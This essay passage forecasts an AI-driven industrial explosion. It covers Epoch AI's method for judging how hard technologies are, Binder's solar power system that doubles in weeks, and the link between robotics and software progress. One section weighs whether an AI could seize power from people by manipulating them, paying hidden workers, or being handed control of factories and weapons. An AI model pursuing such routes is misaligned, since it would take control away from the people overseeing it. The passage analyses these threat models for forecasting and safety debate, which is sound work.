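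The comparison with flies leaves out most of what a factory has to do. A fly larva eats food that other organisms have already made, and it builds only another fly. Self-copying machines would have to extract metals from rock, make chips, and build all the other machines that an economy needs. Flies also double only while food is plentiful. Similarly, a robot that copied itself using a supply of finished motors wouldn't be much evidence of how fast motors can be made. Choosing a slow-breeding animal such as an elephant would also give a much longer doubling time.

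The comparison would be more relevant if engineers could use nanotechnology to build microscopic machines that assemble objects from raw materials. A major scientific review concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict whether the best-known proposal for this would work. Bacteria show that microscopic things can copy themselves, but they don't build large objects such as cars or power lines.

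### Epoch AI's missing half

Forecasters who expect microscopic factories or near-light-speed spacecraft soon after AI automates research are making two separate claims. AI has to become extremely capable, and extremely capable AI has to develop the technology quickly. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds the claim about capability quite plausible, but complains that hardly anyone has worked out how difficult the technologies are. It proposes a method with three steps:

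1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State what the AI can do, for example how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Engineers have sometimes judged a technology correctly long before anyone could build it. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel but gunpowder rockets couldn't. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. About 19 years before the technology was ready, Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio and television around most of the world.

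Epoch admits that it selected these examples because they support its case, and that a list including every failed attempt might look much worse. The examples also concern whether a technology could work, which is easier to calculate than when it will arrive. Tsiolkovsky derived his equation without a rocket, but building one took four decades of engineering. AI might shorten such a delay a great deal, and forecasters who use the method have to estimate by how much.

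A superintelligent AI is hard to model, so Epoch suggests first asking what a billion AI systems could do if each matched the best human experts. If they could build a technology within a few years, smarter systems could too. Smarter systems might also find a method that expert-level systems missed. A negative result would still be useful, because anyone who expected the technology anyway would have to explain which extra ability makes the difference.

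### A solar power system that doubles in weeks

Epoch knew of only one public study that combined a detailed engineering design with assumptions about future AI. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026) assumes that robots do all the work and examines how quickly a solar power system could produce enough energy to build another one.

The basic quantity is the *energy payback time*, which is how long a panel takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has an energy payback time of ten days. For today's solar panels it is about a year, largely because manufacturers design them to last for decades. Binder's panels last one year and are thin plastic films with a light-absorbing layer. Robots unroll the films on the ground and fix them with steel staples. Iron-air batteries store power for the night.

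For a system that sends power 1,000 kilometres, the panels, cables and batteries pay back their energy in 10.4 days. The factories that make them also take energy to build. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new, so each has made fewer panels over which to spread that energy. Binder's condition for the maximum growth rate λ, measured per day, comes to

λ(10.4 + 154λ) = 1.

The 10.4 is the payback time without factories, and 154λ is the time the factories add, which increases with the growth rate. Solving the equation gives a λ of about 0.054, so the system doubles in 13 days. Delays in construction and processing raise the doubling time to 16 days. Across Binder's four designs, it stays between about ten days and a month, even if moving materials adds as much as 12 days at every link in the supply chain.

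The calculation is a strong argument against the view that energy alone would prevent rapid growth. But it gives an upper limit on speed, and other industries could grow more slowly. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but robots, vehicles and silicon chips might, because their supply chains are longer. The design would also use up today's reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, a few times the world's current power use, although engineers could find other sources or designs.

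Nobody has built the system. A catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, but the design needs it to last a year. Showing that a panel survives a year outdoors could take up to a year, unless engineers find a reliable faster test. This delay might not recur once the design works, but doubling every two weeks would begin only after much slower development.

Most importantly for the objection, Binder assumes abundant robot labour at the start. His estimate shows how much could follow from capable robots but gives no evidence about when they will arrive.

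### Whether AI without physical control could seize power

Some forecasts of takeoff end with an AI system taking control from people. Timothy B. Lee disputed this in a 2023 Understanding AI article, *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*. He accepted that AI might rapidly improve its own software, but argued that it would start without control of workers, infrastructure or natural resources, and that intelligence can't replace them.

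Lee's main example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who realized in 1939 that nuclear fission could produce a powerful bomb. Szilard couldn't build one by himself, so he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. The project that followed employed tens of thousands of people. When the bombs were ready, President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use them.

An AI would also depend on people to stay running. Technicians repair data centres, power lines, communications cables and robots. People who control the physical equipment can also recover from attacks on computers. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 200,000 people in Ukraine, but utility workers restored it within hours by bypassing the computers. Lee therefore expected any AI takeover to take decades, which would give people time to respond.

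The usual reply is that an AI doesn't need robots if it can get people to act for it. Bostrom and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, have both argued that a much more intelligent system would be very good at manipulating people. Lee answered that people trust friends, family and others they meet in person more than strangers. An AI might trick some people into sending it money, but he found it hard to imagine many people working secretly for it over months or years.

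The AI Futures Project sees no reason for AI to stop at the level of the best humans in persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, an AI that talks to millions of people could have more influence than any one person with the same skill.

Payment is a better reply to Lee than persuasion, because paid workers don't have to be loyal or know the purpose of a project. People already do physical work for companies whose owners they have never met. But a large project also needs suppliers, banks and permit offices, and any of them may ask questions or refuse to continue. Getting help also doesn't guarantee keeping control. Szilard's letter helped to start an enormous physical project, but others controlled the result.

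People might also give AI control openly, because it is useful. In Forethought's stage of AI-directed labour, companies put AI in charge of workers to produce more. Binder expects competition to push countries towards automation, since a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. He also warns that governments would depend less on citizens as taxpayers and soldiers if machines took over both roles.

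Lee's argument is strong against a sudden takeover by a single AI system acting alone, but it is a much weaker reason to think people will keep control, because it depends on them not handing factories, vehicles and weapons over to AI. Lee recommended caution about automating these, and accepted that a takeover would become more plausible once robots did much of the physical work.

### Whether faster AI research would solve robotics

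Binder argues that a software explosion would also produce capable robots, which might close the gap between digital and physical work sooner than current robot timelines suggest. An AI that could do every remote job would need skills such as spatial reasoning, real-time control and predicting how objects move, because jobs in animation and mechanical engineering require them. He thinks the same skills would let it operate a robot.

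He also argues that hardware isn't the obstacle. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to perform surgery. An AI might do as well with the same machines. But operators did those jobs slowly, with expensive equipment and often in carefully prepared places, so their success doesn't show that a cheap robot could repair a pipe under a sink.

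Researchers could test whether software or hardware limits robots by having skilled people operate them remotely. If the operators could complete most of a plumber's jobs, the remaining problem would be mainly software, which a software explosion could solve. If they failed because the robot's hands were too weak, too wide or unable to feel a thread, engineers would also need better hardware. The test could overstate the hardware problem, though, since an AI might react faster or make better use of sensors than a person.

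Another test would keep the robot and its training data the same and change only the general-purpose AI model that directs it. If each new model made the robot much better at unfamiliar jobs, that would be clear evidence that digital progress carries over to physical work. The evidence so far is mixed. In Anthropic's experiment with language models supervising robot arms, newer models did better than older ones but were still no net help.

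A forecaster could also check whether robots improved faster after AI research sped up at Anthropic. Generalist's robots became much more reliable between November 2025 and April 2026, but the company was also collecting far more data, so the improvement can't be credited to faster AI research. A better measure would be the hours of new recordings a robot needs to reach 99% success on a job it hasn't seen before. If that number fell quickly, AI would be learning to work with less of the data that robots lack. The robots that learned from one demonstration are an early sign of this, though they don't yet succeed 99% of the time.

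With better software, companies would still have to build and test the machines, and by the speed-up formula those steps would limit how much faster development could go. Forecasters should therefore look at how long it takes to get from a new robot hand design to a working hand that survives thousands of hours of use.

The most direct evidence of an industrial explosion would come from robot factories and their suppliers. Companies could report how many hours of human work go into each robot, including making its motors, chips and machine tools. If that number fell towards zero while production grew, robots would be taking over the work of making more robots. If it stayed roughly constant, production could still keep doubling for several years, but only as fast as companies could hire and train more people.
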